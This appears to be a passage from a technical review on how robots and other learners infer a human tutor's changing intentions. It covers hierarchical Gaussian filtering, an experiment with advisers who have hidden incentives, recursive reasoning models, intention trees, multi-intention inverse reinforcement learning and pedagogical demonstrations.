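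Mathys, Legrand and colleagues (2026), in *Robust volatility updates for Hierarchical Gaussian Filtering*, explain a flaw in the original volatility update. When a prediction error is very large compared with the learner's previous uncertainty, the Gaussian approximation can produce a negative precision, which is impossible, so the algorithm stops. A researcher fitting the model to old data can try other parameter values, but a robot can't do that in the middle of a lesson. The flaw could matter to a robot because a sudden change of intention would appear to it as a large prediction error after a period of confidence. In such cases, the learner's belief about volatility can have two peaks, one near its old estimate and another at a much higher value. The repaired update fits a Gaussian near each peak and merges the two, weighted by how well each explains the observation, which guarantees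 a positive precision.

### An adviser with his own incentives

Diaconescu and colleagues recruited 32 men aged 19 to 30 and paired them at random as players and advisers. Each pair sat face to face, and the adviser could communicate only by holding up a blue or a green card. A pie chart showed the player the true odds of the lottery, which ranged from 55:45 to 75:25 in favour of one colour. After the computer drew the winning colour, it showed the adviser a hint that was correct 80% of the time. The game had 192 trials, plus eight on which the player rated the adviser as helpful, misleading or uninformative.

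The player gained a point for each correct prediction and lost a point for each wrong one. He received a bonus of 10 Swiss francs if he finished above 65 points and 20 if he finished above 115. The adviser received his larger bonus if the player finished between 35 and 50 points, and his smaller one if the player finished between 95 and 110. The adviser therefore had reason to help until the player reached 35 points, then to mislead him, and, if the player still passed 50, to help again until he reached 95. The researchers told the player that the adviser had undisclosed incentives and that the adviser's intentions might change.

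Nine of the 16 advisers followed this logic and switched between helping and misleading. Their advice was right 74% of the time. Four helped throughout because they thought it fair for both men to earn the smaller bonus. The remaining three tried to confuse the player from the beginning. Their advice was right only 56% of the time, and only they won the larger bonus.

To connect the player's beliefs with his choices, the researchers assumed that he averages what the adviser and the pie chart tell him:

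b = ζp + (1 − ζ)c

Here p is the expected accuracy of the advice, c is the share of the pie in the recommended colour, and ζ is the weight on the advice. The player then follows the advice with probability

b^β / ( b^β + (1 − b)^β )

where a higher β makes his choices more consistent. If b is 0.6, a player with β = 1 follows the advice 60% of the time, and one with β = 5 follows it 88% of the time. In some of the models β was constant. In others it fell as the player's estimate of the adviser's volatility rose, so that he acted more erratically when he thought the adviser was unstable.

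Diaconescu and colleagues compared 12 models, each combining a way of learning (the full filter, a version with the volatility held fixed, or Rescorla-Wagner) with a way of choosing (from the advice, the pie chart or both, and with constant or volatility-driven consistency). The best model used the full filter, both sources of information and volatility-driven consistency. Its posterior probability was 0.78, meaning that there was an estimated 78% chance that it generated a randomly selected player's choices. The second-best model had a posterior probability of 0.04. The best model's exceedance probability, the probability that it is more common in the population than any of the other 11, was 0.9975. This measures confidence in the ranking, so a fair number of people could still learn in some other way. The comparison also cannot rule out that a model outside these 12 would explain the choices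 better.

The players' ratings of their advisers provide a more direct test. The filter's estimate of the advice's accuracy predicted whether a player rated his adviser as helpful or misleading at a given moment, while the Rescorla-Wagner estimate did not. This result is useful evidence because the researchers fitted the models only to the players' bets.

### What the blindfold changed

The same pairs also played a version in which the adviser wore a blindfold and drew his card from one of six decks. Each deck was right either 80% or 20% of the time. The player could see which deck the card came from but did not know how accurate that deck was. The accuracy of the advice still changed, but nobody intended it to help or mislead.

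| Measure | Intentional advice | Blindfolded adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Player's correct predictions | 73% | 64% |
| Average weight on the advice, ζ | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Full filter beats simpler learning rules | Yes | Yes |
| Volatility affects consistency of choices | Yes | Unclear |

With the decks, players were right 64% of the time. They could have been right about 80% of the time by working out which decks were usually wrong and betting against them, and about 65% of the time by ignoring the cards and always choosing the larger part of the pie. They seem to have gained almost nothing from the unintentional advice, despite having all the information they needed to use it.

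The full filter was still the best learning rule in both versions. Tracking volatility is therefore not specific to reading intentions, since people apparently do it with packs of cards too. The effect specific to intentional advice was that players chose less consistently when they thought the adviser was unstable. In the blindfold version, the data could not distinguish this effect from a constant level of inconsistency. The control results do not support Charlton and colleagues' later claim that the 2014 study showed hierarchical inference uniquely captured intentional advice.

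This generality is mostly an advantage for a robot. The filter can follow a changing source of information without a special theory of people, so the same algorithm could track a worn gripper or an inconsistent tutor. But because the filter is so general, a good fit to someone's choices does not show that the person was reasoning about a mind.

### Individual players and their brains

Diaconescu and colleagues also related the model to personality. Three days before the game, the participants completed a questionnaire on empathy and perspective-taking. Together, κ and ω accounted for half of the variation in the players' questionnaire scores. But there were only 16 players, all men, and a correlation with two predictors can easily be far too large in a group that small.

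*Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues, 2024) gives more reason for doubt. In this later study, 39 people played a similar game twice, two weeks apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between sessions, most parameters scored below 0.5, and κ scored 0.04, or 0.40 without four unusual participants. Part of the problem is that κ is hard to estimate. Even from simulated choices with a known κ, the researchers could recover it only moderately well, at 0.44. The parameter ω was easy to recover, at 0.96, but still differed considerably between sessions, so the way people learn may itself change over two weeks.

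A learner can still use the filter, because the unreliable step is inferring a person's κ and ω from their choices, and a robot's designer can set these values directly. At the group level, participants in the study by Karvelis and colleagues rated the adviser as more helpful when he was more helpful, and the filter's estimates agreed with their ratings.

Charlton and colleagues looked for the filter's calculations in the brain. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 43 people who watched videos of advisers from the earlier face-to-face game. The adviser was reliably helpful for the first 34 trials, changeable for the next 102 and reliably helpful again for the last 34. The filter must compute the error about the advice before the error about volatility, so the researchers expected the related brain signals to appear in the same order. After participants saw the result, activity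 related to the advice error did peak first, at 445 milliseconds, followed by activity related to the volatility error at 535 milliseconds.

Other parts of the sequence fitted the filter less well. A signal related to the precision of the volatility estimate appeared at about 320 milliseconds, although the filter computes this last, and the team found no group-wide signal for the precision of the belief about the adviser. Their analysis also stopped at 550 milliseconds, just after the volatility peak. The two errors appeared in the order the filter predicts, but any process in which people first judge the advice and then reconsider the adviser could produce the same order.

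In this study, the participants' brain responses in the last, steady phase did not differ detectably from those in the changeable phase, though both differed from those in the first. In the model that best fitted their choices, perceived volatility drifted towards a resting level specific to each participant. This level was on average higher than the one the researchers had assumed at the start. Charlton and colleagues suggest that the participants kept seeing the adviser as changeable after he had become steady, perhaps because the last phase was so short. A robot with a similar filter might also be slow to trust a tutor again after she had changed her mind a few times.

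### What could replace the lottery result?

In these experiments the learner had more to go on than the other person's behaviour. After every trial the player saw which colour had come up, and his score moved by a point. The score is an external reward, but the colour matters more to the filter because it supplies u, the value that starts all the updates. A player could still have learned whom to trust without earning points, but he would have had no prediction errors if he had never seen the colours. The filter therefore learned how helpful an adviser was from advice that the player could check against the colour.

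A robot that sees only its tutor's behaviour has no equivalent of the colour. When she puts the red block on the blue one, no result shows whether this accurately demonstrates what she wants. The most natural replacement for u is the tutor's next action. The robot can use inverse planning to predict what she will do if she still has the same goal, then treat the difference between the prediction and her actual move as the error.

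Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the teacher is building a tower, and the only alternative it considers is that she is tidying up. She then drops a block into the box, a move with probability 0.05 if she is building a tower and 0.6 if she is tidying up. The robot's new belief depends on how likely it thinks she was to change goals just before the move.

| Assumed chance that the goal has just changed | Belief in the tower after the move |
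|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.41 |

The assumed probability that the tutor's intention will change has the same role as volatility in the filter. The robot could learn this probability in a similar way, raising it when the tutor's moves keep differing from the robot's predictions and lowering it when they don't. This would satisfy the strong version of learning without a reward.

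The drawback of this substitution is that the probabilities 0.05 and 0.6 come from the robot's assumptions about how people act, whereas the lottery's colour did not depend on the player's beliefs about advisers. If the robot assumes people are more precise than they are, it will keep assigning low probability to ordinary clumsy actions and infer that the tutor keeps changing her mind. Charlton and colleagues had a similar problem even with real outcomes. Their advisers were less consistent in the changeable phase, and a series of right and wrong answers does not clearly distinguish someone whose intentions are shifting from someone who is just unreliable.

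The robot can also use the tutor's next move only to check how well it predicts her, whereas a player could use the lottery result to check whether the advice was good. Helpfulness in this model depends on how advice relates to the truth, so a learner cannot estimate it without some independent information about the truth. The pie chart gave players a little of this information. An honest adviser who passed on his 80% accurate information would recommend the larger part of the pie about 59% of the time, and one who always reversed it would do so about 41% of the time. A player could in principle have told them apart without seeing any results, though only after many trials. The equivalent for a robot would be prior knowledge of what people usually build with blocks.

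A designer can also avoid the question by assuming that the tutor is sincere, meaning that she is trying to show the robot her goal. This is reasonable in most homes, where people rarely have a reason to mislead their robot. The robot would then only track which goal the tutor has. But it would no longer learn whether she is sincere, which is the only thing the filter learned in the experiments.

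The robot might instead check advice by trying it out. If the tutor says to put the widest block at the bottom, the robot can do so and see whether the tower stands. But to count that as success, it must already know that she wants a standing tower. If it has inferred this from her behaviour, the check is a form of inferred reward. A robot that mistakenly thought she wanted a low, flat row would find her advice about towers useless and trust her less.

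Existing work on robots that learn whom to trust still relies on the robot observing the outcome. *Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019) adapted an experiment in which an adult, either a helper or a trickster, told preschool children which of two places to search for a sticker. The humanoid robot stored each episode as a pair, the informant's suggestion and the sticker's true position, and built a separate probabilistic model of each informant. It behaved like five-year-olds, who could tell helpers from tricksters, and with a deliberately impaired model it behaved like younger children, who could not. When it met a stranger, it formed a first impression from its memories of other people, giving more weight to recent and surprising memories. All of this required the robot to find out where the sticker really was.

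### When the other person is modelling the learner

Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge one significant limitation of their model. It describes how the player learns about the adviser, but not how the adviser learns about the player. An adviser who notices that the player has stopped trusting him may start recommending the colour he does not want chosen. A player who foresees this has to consider what the adviser thinks the player thinks, and so on. The researchers argue that this probably mattered little, because more than half of the advisers, nine of 16, reported a fixed strategy. In their results section, however, only seven advisers had a fixed strategy (four constant helpers and three constant confusers), and the other nine adapted to the player's score.

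Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, built a model of this recursive reasoning. A level-0 agent tracks how likely its opponent is to choose each option, much as the filter tracks an adviser's tendency, and does not consider what the opponent might be thinking. A level-1 agent assumes its opponent is a level-0 learner. It estimates how that learner is updating its beliefs, predicts the learner's next choice and responds to it. A level-2 agent must also infer whether its opponent is at level 0 or level 1, and higher levels follow the same pattern.

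The team analysed the choices of 26 people who played against such agents in games of 60 trials. The participants believed they were looking for another person hiding behind a wall or a tree in half the games, and choosing between two slot machines in the other half. The feedback and the four kinds of opponent were the same in both cases. On average, people finished 1.8 points ahead when they thought they were playing a person and 1.3 points behind when they thought they were playing a machine. Against an opponent that chose at random with a fixed bias, this belief made no difference, so the participants had probably not just tried harder in the social games. However, they always played the social games first, so fatigue may have contributed to their lower scores in the slot machine games.

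This study included a hierarchical Bayesian learner like the filter among the models it compared. In the social game, models in which the player reasons about the opponent's beliefs explained people's choices better than models without such reasoning, including the hierarchical learner. Level 2 was the most common. The 2014 advice study did not test any recursive models, so the two results are compatible. Hide and seek also rewards recursion much more than the advice task does, because the opponent adapts to every move and gains whenever the player loses.

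In *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others* (Philippe, Janet and colleagues, 2024), 31 people played a card-matching game with a supposed partner, which was actually a program that switched without warning between cooperating and competing. The best of the models tested runs two learners side by side, one assuming a cooperative partner and the other a competitive one. Both account for how the player's own choices influence the partner, and a controller shifts weight towards whichever learner currently makes the more decisive prediction. This model follows changing intentions without estimating volatility separately, but its designer has to supply the two possible intentions in advance. The study did not compare it with the hierarchical Gaussian filter, so it is unclear which would have done better. These players, too, saw after every trial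 whether they had won.

The computation needed for full recursion grows quickly with depth. Its standard framework is the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent plans while uncertain about both the world and what other agents believe. According to *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, an agent that reasons k levels deep must solve |M|ᵏ planning problems, where |M| is the number of models it considers for the other agent. With ten models and three levels, that is 1,000 hard problems. Stopping at fewer levels reduces the computation, but an agent cannot accurately infer the intentions of one that reasons more deeply than it does. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) partly addresses this by having the shallower agent watch for behaviour that does not match its expectations and treat it as a possible sign of deception.

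Most tutors do not try to outwit their robots, so a learner may seldom need this defence. But a cooperative tutor also responds to what the learner seems to have understood. If the robot hesitates over the third block, she may take the tower apart and build it again more slowly. The filter has no variable for the robot's effect on her, so it could only treat the dismantling as a surprise and raise its estimate of her volatility, even though her intention had not changed.

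## What other levels can a model of a tutor's intentions have?

In the hierarchical Gaussian filter, each level governs how fast the level below it changes. Researchers also call a model hierarchical when large goals contain smaller ones, as when a tutor tries to get the red block in order to build a tower. A third kind of hierarchical model represents what many tasks or tutors have in common, so the robot can use last week's lessons to infer what people in a particular house tend to want. These last two structures both affect how much a learner can conclude from a single action.

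### Goals within goals

A learner that considers only whole projects as possible goals, such as building or tidying, cannot tell which block the tutor needs next. If it considers only immediate goals, such as reaching a particular block, her goal will seem to change every few seconds for no reason. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2022) arranges a person's intentions in levels to track both kinds of goal at once. An extended version, *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025), organises the levels as trees in which every intention has exactly one parent. An intention here is one of a fixed set of labels, such as a place the person is reaching for.

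The robot tracks each level with a Bayesian filter. The filter predicts that the person will keep her intention with probability κ and otherwise switch to one of the alternatives, each equally likely. It then uses Bayes' rule to update this prediction from what she does next. The designer chooses κ, whereas the hierarchical Gaussian filter estimates volatility. The 2025 system used κ = 0.99 and updated 30 times a second, which implies that an intention lasts a little over three seconds on average. It used the same κ at both levels, although the team had argued in 2022 that higher-level intentions change less often.

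Only the bottom level predicts movements directly. To evaluate a project, the robot passes the evidence upward by averaging over the immediate goals that belong to it:

p(movement | project) = Σ p(movement | goal) × P(goal | project)

It then updates its belief about the project and passes the result downward:

P(goal | movement) = P(goal | project, movement) × P(project | movement)

Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the tutor is building and 20% sure that she is tidying, and her hand moves towards the box.

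| Project | Immediate goal | Share of the project before | Probability of the movement | Share of the project after | Overall belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Red block | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Building | Blue block | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tidying | Box | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Tidying | Block on the floor | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The movement has probability 0.1 if she is building and 0.4 if she is tidying, so the probability of tidying rises to 0.5. A flat list of the same four goals would give the same beliefs after this one movement. The tree becomes useful afterwards, because the robot can keep its belief about the project while the immediate goal changes. Once she has the box, the robot will expect her to go for the block on the floor.

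Huang and colleagues tested the method on a task in which a person and a robot arm join four pairs of electrical connectors. The person lines up the pairs in an order the robot does not know, and the robot pushes the halves of each pair together. Two depth cameras follow the person's wrist, and the robot assumes the wrist moves straight towards its goal, with some noise. The bottom level of the tree contains the four connector positions, the area where the loose parts lie, and the robot's own gripper. The upper level represents whether the person wants to work separately or to take hold of the arm and guide it.

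In the 2025 system, the robot moves towards the person's hand when it infers that she wants to guide it. It then switches to a second tree, which checks whether that inference was wrong. If her hand moves towards a connector instead, the robot resumes its task. Ten participants used this system and three simpler ones, with six trials on each.

| System | Average time (seconds) | Failed connections per trial | Participant's energy (joules) |
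|---|---|---|---|
| Robot works separately and tracks only the connectors | 103 | 1.84 | Not applicable |
| Person guides every push | 64 | 0 | 31.8 |
| One intention tree | 171 | 0 | 13.4 |
| Two intention trees | 167 | 0 | 8.9 |

The systems with trees spared people most of the physical work and left no failed connections, but they were the slowest. The comparison is also weak evidence about the hierarchy itself, because the robot that worked separately gave people no way to repair a failure. Any system that let them guide the arm would have had an advantage over it. Guiding the arm has only one immediate goal beneath it in the tree, so a flat list of six goals could have made the same distinctions. The evidence for the second tree is more direct. Participants rated the robot's understanding of how they wanted to interact at 4.7 out of 5 with it and 3.7 without it.

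The robot also relied on the person to recognise success, because it could not detect a failed connection. She inspected the result and guided the arm back if necessary. Her grip on the arm confirmed the robot's inference that she wanted to cooperate. The robot did not learn a new task, since its designers had supplied the possible intentions, their locations and the pushing skill. Huang and colleagues name the fixed set of intentions as a limitation and suggest trees that can add new branches.

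### How much does a movement reveal about a larger goal?

A hand moving towards a block is good evidence that the person wants the block, but weaker evidence about what she is building. The prior should therefore matter more at the upper levels of a tree. *What Are They Up To?* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments, each with 30 participants, that tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern.

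In the simplest experiment, participants watched a hand begin to lift, rotate or move an object. The clip stopped 1.48, 1.56 or 1.64 seconds after the hand started moving, and participants had to identify the action. In another, the hand made three movements that together built a shape, and the clip stopped partway through the last. The remaining two experiments showed two players, and participants judged whether the second was cooperating, either from a single movement or from the arrangement the players were making.

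The researchers made one intention more common than the others. In the first two experiments, it occurred 55% of the time and each of the two alternatives about 22%. In the experiments with two players, the second player usually made the same choice as the first, to cooperate or defect. Participants could learn these patterns from other clips that ran long enough to make the action obvious. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the common intention, then for the rarer ones.

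| What the participant had to infer | Shortest clip | Middle clip | Longest clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single movement | 57 / 38 | 69 / 62 | 96 / 91 |
| A shape built in three movements | 65 / 41 | 78 / 62 | 99 / 93 |
| Cooperation, from a single movement | 65 / 42 | 75 / 66 | 96 / 87 |
| Cooperation, from an arrangement | 64 / 36 | 76 / 56 | 97 / 80 |

The gap between the two percentages measures how far people relied on their expectations. It shrank as they saw more of the movement, as Bayes' rule predicts. It was also larger for shapes than for single movements, and larger for social intentions than for non-social ones. Part of the social gap was there from the start, because participants tended to expect players to mirror each other.

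Bayes' rule explains the difference between the tasks less well. The last movement was visible for the same length of time in each task, and overall accuracy was similar, so people had no obvious reason to trust that movement less when it completed a shape. Chambon and colleagues suggest that the earlier movements prepare people for the answer they expect, and that people then need more evidence to abandon it.

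In *Neural coding of prior expectations in hierarchical intention inference*, Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2017) later had 18 people do similar tasks in a brain scanner. The participants again relied more on their expectations when the clips were shorter and the intentions more abstract. For abstract intentions, the scans also showed a closer link between activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporo-parietal junction, two regions involved in thinking about other minds.

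A robot that infers projects from brief movements will depend on its prior in the same way, and the prior can mislead it. Suppose the robot gives the tutor's true intention a probability of 0.2. A movement nine times as probable under that intention as under the alternatives raises this to 0.69. If the movement is only one and a half times as probable, the probability rises only to 0.27, and the robot still thinks the tutor probably intends something else.

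### Learning what tutors tend to want

The robot can learn a better prior from earlier tasks or other tutors. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, every task has its own reward function, but all of them come from a common distribution with unknown parameters φ. If D is the set of earlier demonstrations, the prior for the next task is

P(R | D) = ∫ P(R | φ) P(φ | D) dφ

The learner works out which rewards are likely under each possible value of φ, then averages the results, giving more weight to values that better explain the earlier tasks. *Learning Dynamical Systems from Multiple Sparse Datasets* (2026) uses the same formula for physical systems and calls the result a learned prior.

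Suppose the robot considers eight arrangements of the blocks, two towers and six flat. Nine of this family's last ten projects were towers. If the robot began by treating every possible share of towers as equally likely, the integral gives a probability of (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83, that the next project is a tower. Each tower then starts with a probability of about 0.42 and each flat arrangement with about 0.03. Suppose also that each of the tutor's moves is three times as likely under the arrangement she wants as under any other. The table gives the probability the robot assigns to the correct arrangement.

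| Moves seen | No learned prior | Learned prior, she wants a tower | Learned prior, she wants a flat arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.44 |

With the learned prior, the robot is more confident after one move that the goal is a tower than it would be after two moves without it. But the same prior slows the robot down when the family does something unusual.

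*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this idea to reward functions that a learner must infer from raw observations. The method first trains on demonstrations of many tasks, then infers the reward for a new task from one or a few demonstrations. It assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. The method in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) does not need the earlier demonstrations to be sorted by task, and it can infer a new reward from a single demonstration.

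Sharing can also fill gaps in what each person demonstrates. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes each person's choices as a weighted mixture of a few patterns that everyone shares. If one person never visits some part of the environment, the method can still estimate her rewards there from other people's behaviour, provided that their behaviour is varied enough to tell the patterns apart. The most demanding calculation runs once per pattern instead of once per person, which made the method up to 13 times faster than fitting 128 tasks separately. But everyone must act in the same environment, and their choices must be mixtures of a few patterns. A streaming service with many users may meet these conditions more easily than a robot with one family.

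### When nobody knows how many intentions there are

These methods do not by themselves identify which demonstrations share an intention, and a single reward fitted to demonstrations with different intentions captures none of them well. An early approach sorted demonstrations into groups and inferred a reward for each, but someone had to choose the number of groups in advance.

A Dirichlet process mixture lets the number grow with the data. It considers each demonstration in turn and either adds it to an existing group or starts a new one. With M demonstrations in total, the prior probabilities are

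P(join group k) = Mₖ / (M − 1 + α)

P(start a new group) = α / (M − 1 + α)

where Mₖ is the number of other demonstrations already in group k, and α controls how readily the learner opens new groups. Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process, after customers who tend to join the fuller tables but occasionally start a new one.

Suppose the robot has seen six towers and four rows, and α is 1. Before the eleventh demonstration, the probabilities are 6/11 for another tower, 4/11 for another row and 1/11 for something new. The tutor then builds an arch. If her actions have probability 0.001 under either existing reward and 0.05 under a new one, multiplying by the prior and normalising gives a 0.83 probability of a new intention. The robot has added an intention to its list, although the designer still had to supply a space of possible rewards that includes arches.

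*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, from July 2026, tests an implementation in a simulated 10×10 grid containing coloured objects. The algorithm alternates between reassigning demonstrations to groups and making small changes to each group's reward. Ten of the 20 demonstrations came from an agent that preferred red objects to blue, and ten from one with the opposite preference. The algorithm sorted them perfectly, scoring 1 on a scale where random grouping scores 0.

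With a third kind of agent and 30 demonstrations, the score fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, although the algorithm reportedly found the right number of groups. The agents' rewards differed more than their behaviour did. One grid contained no blue objects, so the agent that liked blue could only avoid red, and its paths overlapped with those of the third agent.

In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each group has a reward function that represents both the task and, where relevant, the demonstrator's strategy, so the groups need not correspond to intentions. Two people who want the same tower but build it differently could end up in different groups.

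### Switching during a demonstration

Grouping whole demonstrations does not help when a tutor's intention changes partway through, as when the tutor builds a tower and then tidies up. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, instead divide each demonstration into segments with different intentions. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, assumes that there is a fixed number of reward functions and that the next intention depends only on the current one (a Markov chain). Hierarchical Intention Tracking also assumes a Markov chain, but its designer supplies the goals and the switching probabilities, whereas hierarchical inverse Q-learning estimates both the rewards and the switching probabilities from behaviour.

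The learner infers the intentions by expectation-maximisation. It starts with a guess at the rewards and the chances of switching between intentions, then calculates how probable each intention is at every step of the demonstration. It uses those probabilities to re-estimate the rewards and the chances of switching, and repeats. When the environment's dynamics are known, it can find each reward by solving linear equations, because the Boltzmann rule lets it calculate the differences between actions' Q-values from the actions' relative frequencies.

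In a simulated 5×5 grid, an agent headed for one corner but sometimes gave up after hitting barriers. Given enough of the 1,024 demonstrations, the method predicted the agent's actions almost as well as the true model did. A rival method, which assumes rewards drift smoothly, recovered the goal-seeking behaviour well but the giving-up behaviour poorly.

The team then analysed mice in a labyrinth with 127 locations. For mice short of water, the method found one intention that led to the water and another that led back to the entrance, which the researchers called "thirsty" and "tired". The method predicted held-out behaviour better than the rival method did, but nobody can check the labels against what the mice wanted.

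In a third test, nine mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave a reward at a time. The researchers' statistical criterion supported either two or three intentions, and they chose three because three were easier to interpret. The mice chose correctly 86% of the time under the intention labelled "exploitation", and 64% and 56% of the time under the other two. The model's description of each situation included whether recent choices had been rewarded, so the model did not infer intentions from actions alone.

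People also change their minds because of things that happened much earlier, such as the fifth collapse of a tower. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM; Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) therefore replaces the Markov chain with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the demonstration. On the labyrinth data, PRISM had a test log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method that uses a short, fixed history. Values closer to zero are better.

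PRISM also analysed BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings in which people control robot arms remotely. It found four phases without using labels, and the researchers named them approach, grasp, carry and idle. These phases are closer to the immediate goals in an intention tree than to what the person wanted to achieve. No robot learned a task from the result. PRISM also needs the complete recording before it starts, so it could not follow a tutor live.

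### What an extra level costs

Extra levels add computation, because the learner must evaluate more possible explanations of the same actions. A Dirichlet process mixture requires especially heavy computation, since the learner has to plan under the rewards it considers for each group. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) states that full Bayesian inference in such models is generally infeasible, and that the usual approximations scale poorly when neural networks represent the rewards.

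The July 2026 work divided the demonstrations among several processors to save time. Eight processors made the algorithm 4.79 times faster, but the grouping score fell from 0.80 with one processor to 0.14. Each processor changed the rewards slightly, so the merging step treated copies of one group as different groups. The researchers think updating the rewards in one place could fix this. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning avoids most of the sampling, but it returns a single estimate of each reward with no measure of uncertainty.

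Someone must also make choices at each level, such as the shape of the tree, the number of intentions or the value of α. Inferring some of these from data still leaves others to be chosen. In the two-agent experiment, the algorithm still had three or four groups after 300 rounds with every value of α tested, and it reached the correct two only in a longer run of 500 rounds.

The upper-level prior also needs a source. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) points out that a higher level can draw on more evidence than any one setting provides, because it can pool observations from many settings. But a hundred moves in one tower-building lesson are still evidence about only one project. In the family example, the robot needed ten projects to learn how common towers were, and it started from the designer's assumption that every share was equally likely. A robot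 in a new home has no earlier projects to learn from.

A manufacturer could supply a prior learned in other homes, but that prior may depend on earlier judgements of success. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, learns a shared representation from all users' recorded behaviour, then fits rewards for groups of users to their preference labels on individual segments of behaviour. A robot that started with those rewards would already have benefited from evaluative feedback, even if its new tutor never judged anything it did. The strong version of learning without a reward would require a prior learned from demonstrations alone, as in the 2018 work on meta-inverse reinforcement learning.

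## What changes when the tutor acts in order to teach?

Inverse planning assumes that the tutor is only trying to complete a task while a robot watches. A tutor who knows that the robot is trying to learn may take a longer route, repeat a step or pick up a different block, because she also cares what the robot will conclude.

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) gives an example with three blocks. Green and red lie close together, and blue lies further away. The tutor wants blue next to green. If she moves blue across to green, it also ends up beside red, so the robot can't tell which neighbour she intended. If she moves green across to blue instead, red stays behind and the goal is clear. Both demonstrations succeed, but only the second is a good pedagogical demonstration, meaning one that the tutor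 chooses so that an observer can tell what the goal is.

### Choosing a demonstration for what it reveals

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, built a model of this choice on top of inverse planning. A tutor who is only doing the task gives demonstration d with probability P_do(d | g), which follows from the Boltzmann rule. A literal learner assumes that every tutor behaves this way and applies Bayes' rule:

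P_literal(g | d) ∝ P_do(d | g) × P(g)

A tutor who is showing the task works through the same calculation from the learner's side. She then favours demonstrations that would leave a literal learner with a strong belief in her true goal:

P_show(d | g) = P_literal(g | d)^α / Σ P_literal(g | d′)^α

The sum runs over every demonstration d′ that the tutor considers, and α sets how strongly she prefers the informative ones. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) also models a pragmatic learner, who expects the tutor to choose this way and therefore uses P_show instead of P_do in Bayes' rule.

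Suppose the three-block tutor wants blue beside either green or red, and the learner considers both goals equally likely. The table shows the case where she wants green, with α = 2. If she wanted red, the last two rows would swap their probabilities.

| Demonstration | Probability when doing | Literal learner's belief in green | Probability when showing | Pragmatic learner's belief in green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
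| Move blue to the other two | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Move green to blue | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Move red to blue | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A tutor who acts in order to teach gives the clear demonstration about twice as often, which helps even a literal learner. The pragmatic learner gains a little more by reasoning that a tutor who wanted red would almost never have moved green.

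The formula for P_show ignores the tutor's own effort. In the version that Milli and Dragan (2019) use in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, the tutor plans for a modified reward that balances the two:

r′ = r + κ × (increase in the literal learner's belief in the true goal)

When κ, the weight the tutor gives to the learner's belief, is 0, she just does the task. Suppose an extra step loses her one point but leaves the learner's belief 0.4 higher than the direct route would. With κ = 2, the higher belief is worth 0.8 points to her, less than the point she loses, so she skips the step. With κ = 5, it is worth 2 points, so she takes the step.

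### What people do when asked to show

Ho and colleagues tested whether people change their behaviour in this way. In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a small grid with three possible goals. The researchers told half of them where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. The other half earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner then did on the task. The partner would see their moves but did not know the goal.

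People showing which goal they were heading for chose routes that ruled out the other goals early, even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway. For two of the goals, they took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. They also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

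The second experiment, with 58 people, used a grid of coloured tiles. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. People doing the task took efficient routes to the finish. People showing it crossed several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and stepped back and forth between safe colours. They revisited a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those doing the task. The two groups earned about the same number of points because safe tiles carried no penalty, so this experiment provides little evidence about how much people would give up to teach.

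Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the tutor is only doing the task. It recovered the reward functions more accurately from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it. The algorithm received no score and no feedback on its estimates, so this is inference under the strong version of learning without a reward. But the designers had specified which features could matter and that no coloured tile could be worth more than zero, and the algorithm did not have to learn any new skill.

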